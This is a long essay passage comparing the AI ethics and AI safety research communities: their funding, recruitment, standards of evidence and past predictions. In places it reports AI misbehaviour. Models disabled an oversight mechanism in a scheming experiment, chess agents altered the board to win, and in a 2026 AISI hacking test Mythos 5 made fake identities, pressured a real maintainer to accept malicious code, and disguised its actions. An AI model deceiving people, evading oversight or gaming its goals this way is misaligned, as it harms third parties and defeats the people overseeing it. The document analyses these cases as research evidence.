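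People can limit the harm of global warming by emitting less greenhouse gas (mitigation) or by preparing for the changes (adaptation), for example with flood defences and better water management. Policymakers regarded adaptation as an important option in the 1980s. But for much of the next two decades, campaigners for emissions cuts found the subject awkward, according to *Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*. It repeats an older comparison, that campaigners treated adaptation with "the same distaste that the religious right reserves for sex education in schools". Both groups feared that preparing people for the consequences would encourage the behaviour. Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness" in 1992.

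The taboo distorted practical decisions. Policymakers in the Philippines began to worry about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. Campaigners for emissions cuts often cited malaria, but one study found that the number of people at risk would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7%. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, partly blamed the UN climate treaty, whose narrow definition of climate change created a bias against adaptation. Under the treaty, adaptation meant only the extra measures that greenhouse gases make necessary, which offers little to a town that would flood anyway.

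Research on adaptation lagged as well. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), in which the UN's climate panel summed up the science for governments, described the literature on what adaptation could achieve as less developed than the literature on mitigation. A taboo would produce such a gap, but the panel didn't mention one, and adaptation is also hard to generalize about because the answers depend on the place. Pielke and his colleagues did not count how many researchers had avoided the subject, and they were arguing for adaptation themselves. Mongabay's *Societies must adapt to global warming, mitigation alone is not the answer* (2007) reported that one of them, Daniel Sarewitz, complained of an "obsession" with human effects on climate.

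The taboo ended mainly because circumstances changed. Pielke and colleagues gave three reasons why nobody could enforce it any longer. Past emissions had made some warming unavoidable, and cuts would take decades to have a visible effect. People were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as building on coasts, as Hurricane Katrina had shown in New Orleans. And developing countries, which would suffer most, had demanded help with adaptation in the Delhi Declaration of 2002. Gore eventually changed his mind too, because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke quotes him telling *The Economist*, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention". The old assumption persisted for a while, and in *LA Times on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) was still objecting to the idea that supporting adaptation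 must weaken support for mitigation.

### Badges in AI

Gore's old objection is the distraction argument applied to a different subject. If the argument has the same effect in AI, one would expect ethics researchers to avoid topics they are well placed to study, for fear of helping existential safety researchers.

The rivalry may well be keeping ethics researchers from studying what the world would be like after AGI arrives. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only safety papers try to imagine it. Ethics researchers know a lot about the questions such a world would raise, including who would own the machines, what would happen to wages and how people could appeal against decisions. Some of them avoid the topic because they don't believe AGI is coming, and people have no duty to plan for something they don't expect. Others think that discussing AGI advertises the companies' products. Only the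 worry about advertising is a taboo like Gore's. Ethics researchers have given both reasons publicly, but nobody has measured how common each is.

Other topics have crossed over easily. Papers on jailbreaking language models now appear at the ethics conferences. Reward modelling, in which a system learns people's preferences from their judgments, began as a safety topic. About 10% of the papers that ignore the other field deal with it, and the share is higher among papers that take the other field seriously (15 of the 59 bridging papers and 12 of the 32 confrontational ones). Many ethics researchers dislike the way safety researchers approach alignment, but the subject is not taboo among them, since they study it and argue about whose values a system should learn.

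### Who pays and whom they recruit

Money is the easiest of these influences to see. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, keeps a running list of AI safety funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The figures here come from the list as it stood on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
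| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough because some figures are guesses, some money passes through two funders on the list, and Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Even so, spending on AI safety seems likely to at least double in a year.

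Funding for AI ethics is harder to total because much of it comes from general foundations and universities. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), while DAIR had $3.7 million when it opened. This comparison exaggerates the difference because DAIR was new and FAR.AI was established, but the difference is probably still large.

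Many safety funders pay only for work on catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, automatically filters out applications unrelated to those risks. AI companies and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, and the projects in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include tests of whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks or help to cause large-scale harm. These funders aim to prevent catastrophes, and they would probably spend the money the same way if the two communities got on well.

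Recruitment may matter more in the long run, because changing fields is hard. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that institutions, as well as researchers' own ambitions, determine how researchers spread themselves over problems. The AI safety field has built such institutions. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them in 2026. It offers up to $200,000 to anyone moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, and takes 12 days on average to decide. Halcyon Futures, another funder, says it has supported 200 career changes. Engineers who would rather study hiring software have to look for funding elsewhere.

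The people who judge applications often come from the same community too. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to direct about $45 million in its first round, has fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. None of the fifteen is known mainly for work in AI ethics.

Some safety money has started to reach subjects that ethics researchers have studied for years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round, including $8 million through a "Fairness Track". The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, gave $1.95 million of its $7.08 million in 2025 grants to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to serve both communities. A Berlin foundation launched a €50 million safety fund in September 2026 that covers concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on social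 behaviour. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects. The UK's AI Safety Institute moved the other way in February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias, though politicians made that choice.

These figures don't show that funders or employers turn people away because of which camp they belong to. Someone could test this by sending funders the same proposal under two CVs, one listing FAccT papers and the other listing LessWrong posts. Funders could also publish the outcomes for similar applicants from each side. They mostly publish totals and winners' names.

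### What happens when a star dies

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea on biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They studied the 452 scientists, from a group of 12,935 elite life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. About 41% died suddenly, which makes the comparison more reliable because nobody could have prepared for those deaths.

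They identified the small subfields around each star's recent papers with an algorithm that groups articles by content, ignoring who cites or works with whom. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. The central papers of the matched subfields came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the stars were of similar age. They counted the papers in both groups before and after the death, leaving out the star's own.

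After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by around 5%, although that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew mostly on research from outside it. The number of papers by non-co-authors that ended up in the most-cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%, while the number of their little-cited papers hardly changed.

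The stars had probably not blocked anyone directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% where the star had been especially highly cited and only 4% elsewhere, so Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading researcher. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where the remaining researchers formed a tight group, or where the star's friends sat on grant panels. The evidence from those comparisons is weaker, and several of the differences could be due to chance.

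AI has no comparable experiment because its leading figures are still alive and working. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields that work differently from the life sciences, and AI moves much faster. The star scientists they studied deterred newcomers by being very good at their subject, whereas a newcomer to AI may worry more about being attacked publicly. Yudkowsky's fame has not kept people out of safety research, which has grown much faster than ethics research.

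If the rivalry deters anyone in AI, it would deter those who want to work across the divide. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one community, and in biomedicine outsiders seemed to avoid tight groups. Bristow and colleagues also left some names out of their acknowledgements, which is slight direct evidence of fear.

### The case for rival groups

Separation can also be useful. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that a scientific community often does better when its members don't all back the most promising idea. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, and most geologists rejected continental drift. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it, and they turned out to be right. Kitcher thought geology was better off because of them, even if they were unreasonable at the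 time.

His main example is a group of $N$ chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use either of two methods, and at most one of the methods will work. If $n$ chemists use method $i$, the chance that it succeeds is $p_i(1 - e^{-kn})$. Here $p_i$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and $k$ measures how quickly effort pays off. If method 1 is the better one, the number of chemists who should use it is

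$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

and the rest should use method 2. Some chemists should work on the worse method whenever $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 < kN$.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, $k$ is 0.05, and the two methods have a 60% and a 30% chance of working. If every chemist sensibly picks the better method, the group has a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 57 use the better method and 43 use the worse one, the chance is 83%.

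Ambition can produce nearly the same result. If the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the winning method has an equal chance of getting it, some will switch to the less crowded method to improve their odds. In this example they settle at 72 and 28, which gives the group an 81% chance of success. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes the related argument that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first can spread researchers efficiently over different programmes.

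The result depends on conditions that Kitcher mostly spells out. The researchers must want the same thing and be able to recognise it when they find it. The weaker approach must have a reasonable chance of success, and there must be enough people to divide between the approaches. He also assumes that each researcher knows roughly how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, in work described in Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that the results of both models no longer hold after small changes to two of the main assumptions. Romero (2017) adds in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that rewarding whoever is first discourages people from repeating each other's studies, so the argument works only if first results are usually correct.

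Kitcher also shows how a research community can get stuck. If a method needs a critical mass of people before it produces anything, a researcher who switches to it alone will achieve nothing, so no one switches. His remedy is for a laboratory director to move the whole team together. This problem may be why so few people work across AI ethics and AI safety. One person who writes a paper on both bias and robustness to attack gains little from it, but an institute that moved twenty people onto the combination might make progress.

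The argument fits AI only partly, because the two communities mostly work on different problems. It fits best where they study the same one, such as how to explain what an opaque model is doing, because one side's approach might succeed if the other's fails. Even here the chemists had an advantage, because they could check whether a molecule had the right structure, while people disagree about when an explanation of a model is good enough.

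The argument also doesn't determine how many people should study biased court software and how many should study biological weapons. Kitcher treats that as part of the larger problem of distributing scientists across fields, and notes that the difficulty of retraining is an obstacle. The chemists need only one of their methods to work, but society needs both kinds of research if both communities are right about the dangers they study.

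### Which gaps the rivalry explains

The rivalry probably explains only a few of the gaps in AI research. It is a plausible cause when a group neglects a problem that it is able to study and that should matter by the group's own standards. Most gaps do not meet both conditions. Safety researchers rarely have the training to interview warehouse workers, for example, and ethics researchers rarely have the access to a company's best model that they would need to study whether it hides its reasoning.

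Specialisation probably also explains the lack of bridging papers on robustness. About a fifth of the papers that ignore the other field cover robustness, but none of the confrontational papers do. A feud could explain why so few researchers engage with the other field, but not why those who do never write about robustness. More likely, people who write about another field's views tend to work on values and governance rather than engineering.

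The rivalry may discourage research on life after AGI, if some ethics researchers avoid the topic for fear of helping AI companies. It may also discourage research on what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, the gradual damage that many small AI failures might do to society. Studying accumulative risk requires knowledge of job markets and news media, which ethics researchers have, and of the paths to irreversible collapse, which safety researchers think about. Anyone who studies it has to convince ethics colleagues that they aren't promoting fears of catastrophe, and safety colleagues that the work is still about existential risk.

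Safety researchers also overlook useful evidence. Courts, employers and welfare offices have used faulty software for years, and ethics researchers, journalists and judges have documented what happened. Their records show how long an institution keeps trusting a system that is pursuing the wrong goal, who notices first, and how hard it is to switch the system off. These are central questions for anyone worried about losing control of AI, and reading the records takes no special training. Some safety researchers may think that old, simple software reveals little about much more capable systems. Others may have assumed that work from the other camp wasn't worth reading, which is the stereotype Merton described.

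## How the rivalry affects what counts as evidence

Many AI ethics and AI safety researchers would reject each other's work even if they read it, because the two communities have different standards of proof. Ethics researchers mostly trust tests of software already in use, accounts from people it has harmed, and peer-reviewed papers. Safety researchers worry about systems that may not exist yet, so they rely more on failures they provoke in the laboratory, forecasts, theoretical arguments, and preprints and forum posts without formal review. Each standard suits the problems its community studies. But people who distrust a group can also apply a standard unfairly, by demanding proof from their opponents that they don't demand from their allies.

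### Audits and testimony in AI ethics

Ethics researchers value audits partly because companies respond to them. After Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates of three face-analysis programs, all three makers released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and these misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that the publicity, and not just general progress, led the three companies to improve.

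An audit measures only what its designers thought of measuring, so many ethics researchers also count testimony from people who have lived with a system as evidence. Technology companies are much less receptive to it. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 people who work with AI or campaign about it. One was a woman of colour whose team made virtual-reality software that gave her white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours, first citing research on why diversity brings customers back, then describing her own reaction to the white hands. Her colleagues told her that nobody had asked for it, and they eventually made the hands grey.

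Other interviewees tried to turn ethics into numbers. One engineer disliked model cards because two people might answer the same question differently, so his team wrote software to fill in as much of the card as possible. Widder concludes that AI ethics has gained respect inside companies by imitating engineering, and that this makes lived experience count for less. Most of the 75 interviewees worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence of what persuades technology companies than of what persuades FAccT reviewers.

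Ethics researchers also judge a claim by who makes it. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of a podcast that Bender co-hosts, criticised a news article about a report that warned of an "extinction-level threat" from AI. The article stressed that the US government had commissioned the report but, the newsletter complained, gave no context about the organisation that wrote it. Readers need that context, but it wouldn't tell them whether the report was right.

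### Forums, forecasts and provoked failures in AI safety

The closest counterpart to Widder's study on the safety side is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues. Ahmed presented the research at Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), where Narayanan also works, so this is a view from outside the safety field. Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

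They think these activities reinforce each other, and give the example of an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, chooses a career with the community's help, joins an AI company, and spends evenings reading research on the community's forums. The prizes are the most unusual of these activities. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates about AI. (FTX went bankrupt two months later.) In a competition like that, an argument counts as evidence if it persuades the judges.

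Ahmed and her colleagues describe how a community maintains its beliefs, but this doesn't show that the beliefs are false. Someone could write a similar account of AI ethics, which has its own conferences, institutes and foundations, but Ahmed's team deliberately left that to others.

Safety researchers have practical reasons for avoiding peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Transformer is a newsletter whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of AI safety, so its criticism comes from a friendly source. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, looked into why safety researchers outside universities don't submit to the usual venues, one reason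 was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". One drawback is that newcomers who study the inner workings of models keep reinventing old methods, as researchers in language processing complain.

Company secrecy also distorts the record. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This account is hard to reconcile with the view that companies only exaggerate the danger, but it supports the wider suspicion that they choose what the public gets to know.

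Laboratory experiments are the safety community's closest equivalent to an audit. Researchers typically put a model in an invented situation designed to elicit misbehavior. In one experiment, they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", then let them discover that their developers wanted something else and that the models could disable an oversight mechanism. Some models disabled it. Many safety researchers count this as evidence of scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want.

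Some of the sharpest criticism of these experiments came from twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the experiments to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such results caused great excitement until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs asking for an orange over and over. Funding for the field dried up after Terrace published.

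Summerfield and his colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, which they say relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models as if they had human motives. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. An anecdote about a model, like the testimony of the woman with the white hands, proves that something can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

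Safety researchers also face a problem that auditors mostly don't. They want to show that a system will never do something terrible, and no number of clean tests can show that. If a model behaves well in $n$ independent tests, the highest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if it handled a million tasks a day. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, which many safety researchers doubt. These limits of testing help explain why they fall back on theory.

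Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes requiring stronger proof for safety claims the more severe and permanent a failure would be. In a pilot count of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing independent checks could be as high as 27.8%. The measure is also harsh, because others usually can't attempt a replication until a paper is published. Without the same count for ethics papers, it's impossible to say which community checks its work better.

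### Reviewers who judge the result

The ethics standard has the advantage of peer review, but reviewers have biases too. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a behavioural psychology journal versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. In some versions the results supported the view that behavioural psychologists presumably held, and in others they contradicted it.

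On a scale from 0 to 6, the reviewers gave the same methods an average of 4.2 when they liked the results and 2.4 when they didn't. Mahoney had also made an unintentional mistake in the manuscript. About a quarter of the reviewers who liked the results noticed it, compared with about 70% of those who didn't. The gap in scores is large, though the groups were small and Mahoney inferred what the reviewers believed from the journal they worked for.

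The doctors in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations discount a result because of who reported it, while Mahoney's reviewers marked a study down because of what it found. Both could easily happen in AI research. A FAccT reviewer might find the methods of a paper on AI scheming weak mainly because she dislikes the conclusion, though the methods might really be weak. LessWrong has the same problem, since its readers vote posts up and down.

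Luck also affects which papers pass peer review. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent 882 papers to two committees. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the review were repeated. Peer review is still a real test, but a forum post may have passed a harder one if it has held up to close criticism from dozens of hostile experts.

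### How the salt literature divided

Researchers have argued for decades about whether whole populations should eat less salt. Supporters point out that salt raises blood pressure, while opponents argue that very low intakes may be harmful too. In *Why do we think we know what we know?*, Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016) collected 269 reports on the question, about two-thirds of them comments, letters and narrative reviews. They judged that 54% supported salt reduction, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive.

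A report on salt was about 1.5 times as likely to cite a report that agreed with it as one that didn't, after allowing for age, type of report and journal. This figure is an odds ratio, but it is close to a ratio of probabilities because only about 6% of the possible citations existed. Researchers also mostly wrote with their own side. Based on the index that Trinquart and his colleagues report, about 83.5% of co-authorships were between people with the same position, almost the same as the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller found in AI. The comparison is loose, since salt researchers had three positions on one question and the AI communities mostly work on different questions. The way authors are labelled also inflates both figures somewhat.

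The most worrying result is that systematic reviews, which are supposed to gather all the good evidence on a question, often included different studies. Ten reviews used 48 original studies between them. If one review included a study, the chance that another did was only 27%, and for randomised trials it was 15%. Reviews that supported salt reduction included 43.7% of the supportive studies, compared with 23.0% in the other reviews. The gap was even wider for contradictory studies, which were more likely to be included in reviews that contradicted salt reduction.

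That could be cherry-picking, but the causation could also run the other way, since a review that includes more supportive studies for honest reasons will tend to reach a supportive conclusion. The studies also covered different groups of patients and different outcomes, which explains some of the low overlap. And a citation may be a criticism, so citing the other side doesn't always show an open mind. Trinquart and his colleagues acknowledge that last problem, and say they don't want to take sides about salt.

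Bruce Neal, who chaired the Australian arm of a salt-reduction campaign and disclosed that role, objected that Trinquart's team had not assessed the quality of the research. He points out in *The salt wars described but not explained* that climate science had loud advocates and polarised views even though there was little real uncertainty. He thinks the evidence, though imperfect, clearly favours eating less salt, and that food companies have kept the argument going.

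O'Donnell, Mente and Yusuf, who had published some of the disputed research, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Accepting what we don't know will lead to progress*. Of the original studies, 60% were contradictory or inconclusive, while 73% of the guidelines were supportive. They took this to mean that the advice went further than the science justified, and they wanted advocates kept off guideline committees.

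The measurements didn't settle the dispute, or even the question of what they meant. A literature split into two camps doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between them, because one camp may be right. O'Donnell and his colleagues suggested separating original data from commentary before counting who agrees with whom, which is useful here because much of the public argument about AI is commentary.

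### One test under both standards

In July 2026 AISI, where Summerfield's team worked, produced the kind of case the team had been asking safety researchers to handle carefully. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff gave seven models a set of hacking exercises on simulated networks, 122 runs in all. They left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' safeguards to see the most the models could do. In 10 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

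In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." When challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

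For safety researchers this is strong evidence, because a theory had predicted that a system with a difficult goal might deceive people to reach it, and this agent did. AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone, and its staff wrote that they had not seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world before. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own assessment also described severe overreach and dishonesty.

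The case is weaker as a measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43, or 21%. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single episode. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed, although it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. These results don't show how often the model would do such things for an ordinary customer.

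It also matters whether the model knew that its targets were real. The technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, calls this uncertain. AISI's own account gave mixed evidence, and AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. An agent that lies to people it believes are fictional is less alarming than one that knows they are real, although the maintainer faced the same danger either way.

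An ethics researcher would start instead with a volunteer programmer who had never agreed to take part in an experiment. AISI chose to leave internet access on, had no live monitoring of the runs, and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. It admits all of this in its report. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, which was responsible but makes the episode harder for outsiders to check. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour. But when Scientific American asked to speak to the institute's staff, the government didn't make them available.

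No prominent AI ethics researcher seems to have responded to the July test in detail, even though it involved an identifiable person and a clear question of responsibility. The closest thing to an ethics response came from journalists. In *‘Going rogue’*, Kamal Ahmed (Fortune, 2026) argued that talk of AI "going rogue" benefits the companies by making human responsibility disappear. He quoted Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which designers, companies and users all pass the blame along, but her comment came months before the test. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) also disliked the word, but he took the incidents seriously and discussed researchers' calls for a slowdown.

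Kamal Ahmed also quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that the agents "in the Anthropic case" were only doing what people had told them to do. Seth was probably talking about four earlier incidents. Anthropic explained that testers in those incidents had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access when they were actually online. Seth's remark is reasonable for them, but it fits the July test much less well, because nobody asked Mythos 5 to invent people.

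Each standard leads to a finding the other would have missed. Studying the model's behaviour, as safety researchers do, shows that the agent turned to deception without being told to, and that the faulty prompts don't fully explain why. The questions an ethics researcher would ask reveal the tester's own mistakes, and most of the changes AISI promised, such as live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, correct those mistakes.

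### Past claims and what happened

The two communities' standards can also be compared by whose claims came true. Nobody seems to have checked this systematically, so any list of examples is selective. In the clearest cases, ethics researchers have been right about how existing systems affect people but have underestimated what later systems could do. Safety researchers have been right about some of the ways that capable systems misbehave, but less reliable about when the danger would arrive.

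The ethics community made its best predictions by looking closely at things that already existed. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, and found pornography, images of rape and racist stereotypes. Two years later the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in its successor, LAION-5B, and the organisers took the collection down. The community's warnings about face recognition also proved correct. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after a program matched his driving-licence photograph to security footage.

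Predictions about the limits of language models have done much worse. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They showed GPT-2, a language model of the time, failing to complete "three plus five equals" and giving useless advice to someone facing a bear with only a few sticks. Models can now handle both prompts easily. If, as Bender and Koller could reply, a good answer isn't the same as understanding, then GPT-2's failures were never evidence for their argument.

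*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that too much writing about AI, including much of AI ethics, assumes that the products work. It collected cases in which products didn't work, and pointed out that fears of losing control assume the industry can get a system to carry out any clearly stated goal. The criticism was fair for much of the software on sale at the time, and it still applies to a good deal of it.

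The argument was a poor guide to the most advanced systems, which by 2026 could work towards a stated goal for hours. The July test suggests that it also had a gap from the start. Mythos 5 didn't work very well, since the maintainer saw through it and the attack failed, but it was still dangerous because it was capable enough to keep trying. A system that works some of the time can do damage that a useless one can't, and it may be harder to control than one that works reliably.

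Safety theorists can claim some successes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that systems would find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. Summerfield and his colleagues describe a later experiment in which agents told to beat a strong chess program sometimes won by altering the board. The July test partly supports the writers who expected deception, though AISI can't say how common the behaviour is.

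But safety researchers have also raised alarms that came to nothing. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that a small project could produce an AI that improved itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. So far progress has come from several large companies that spend enormous sums and stay fairly close to one another in capability. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that the rapid stage hasn't begun. That is possible, but it also means that nothing that has happened since 2008 could have proved him wrong.

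## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Ethics researchers have also predicted that the safety community's warnings will distract from present harms. People who make this distraction argument believe that present harms get less attention, money or political will than they would if nobody talked about existential risk. To prove this, they have to show that present harms lost something because of talk of extinction. It isn't enough to show that extinction gets a lot of attention, or that governments neglect the victims of faulty software, since governments might neglect them anyway.

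In 2023, Blake Richards and three colleagues suggested that talk of extinction could draw attention from present harms because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which topics lose attention. A newspaper that makes room for a story about extinction might drop one about biased hiring software, or one about cryptocurrency.

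There are at least five versions of the argument, and evidence for one is often no help to another.

| What loses out | What would have to happen | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | Experiments |
| Press coverage | Editors run fewer stories about present harms | Counts of articles over time |
| Research money | Funders move grants from one subject to the other | Grant records |
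| Lawmakers' time | Committees drop hearings or bills on present harms | Legislative records |
| Scrutiny of companies | Executives raise extinction in order to escape it | Internal documents and lobbying records |

In 2026, the argument that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is mostly about companies. Lennard was responding to Altman, Amodei and Musk, who had all, within about a week of each other, called for AI development to slow down. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", and found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing. She didn't claim to know what the executives believe, since the talk would be convenient whether or not they meant it.

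Gebru told Duran that the billionaires' "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and apocalypse if they don't. In October she told Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that the industry is shaping the rules to its own advantage. Two days earlier, leaders of the biggest AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026).

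In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine, premise by premise, the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They list four effects that critics attribute to such talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing bills about future systems. For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction.

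Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their criticism is still useful, because none of the four effects is in itself a setback for work on present harms. For example, executives could dominate a debate that also led to better rules on hiring software. But for several of the effects, they found only that evidence was missing, which is a reason to look for it.

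### Whether people worry less about present harms

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

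Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

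In the first experiment, respondents then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, but the question mixed capability with likelihood by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this, and in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

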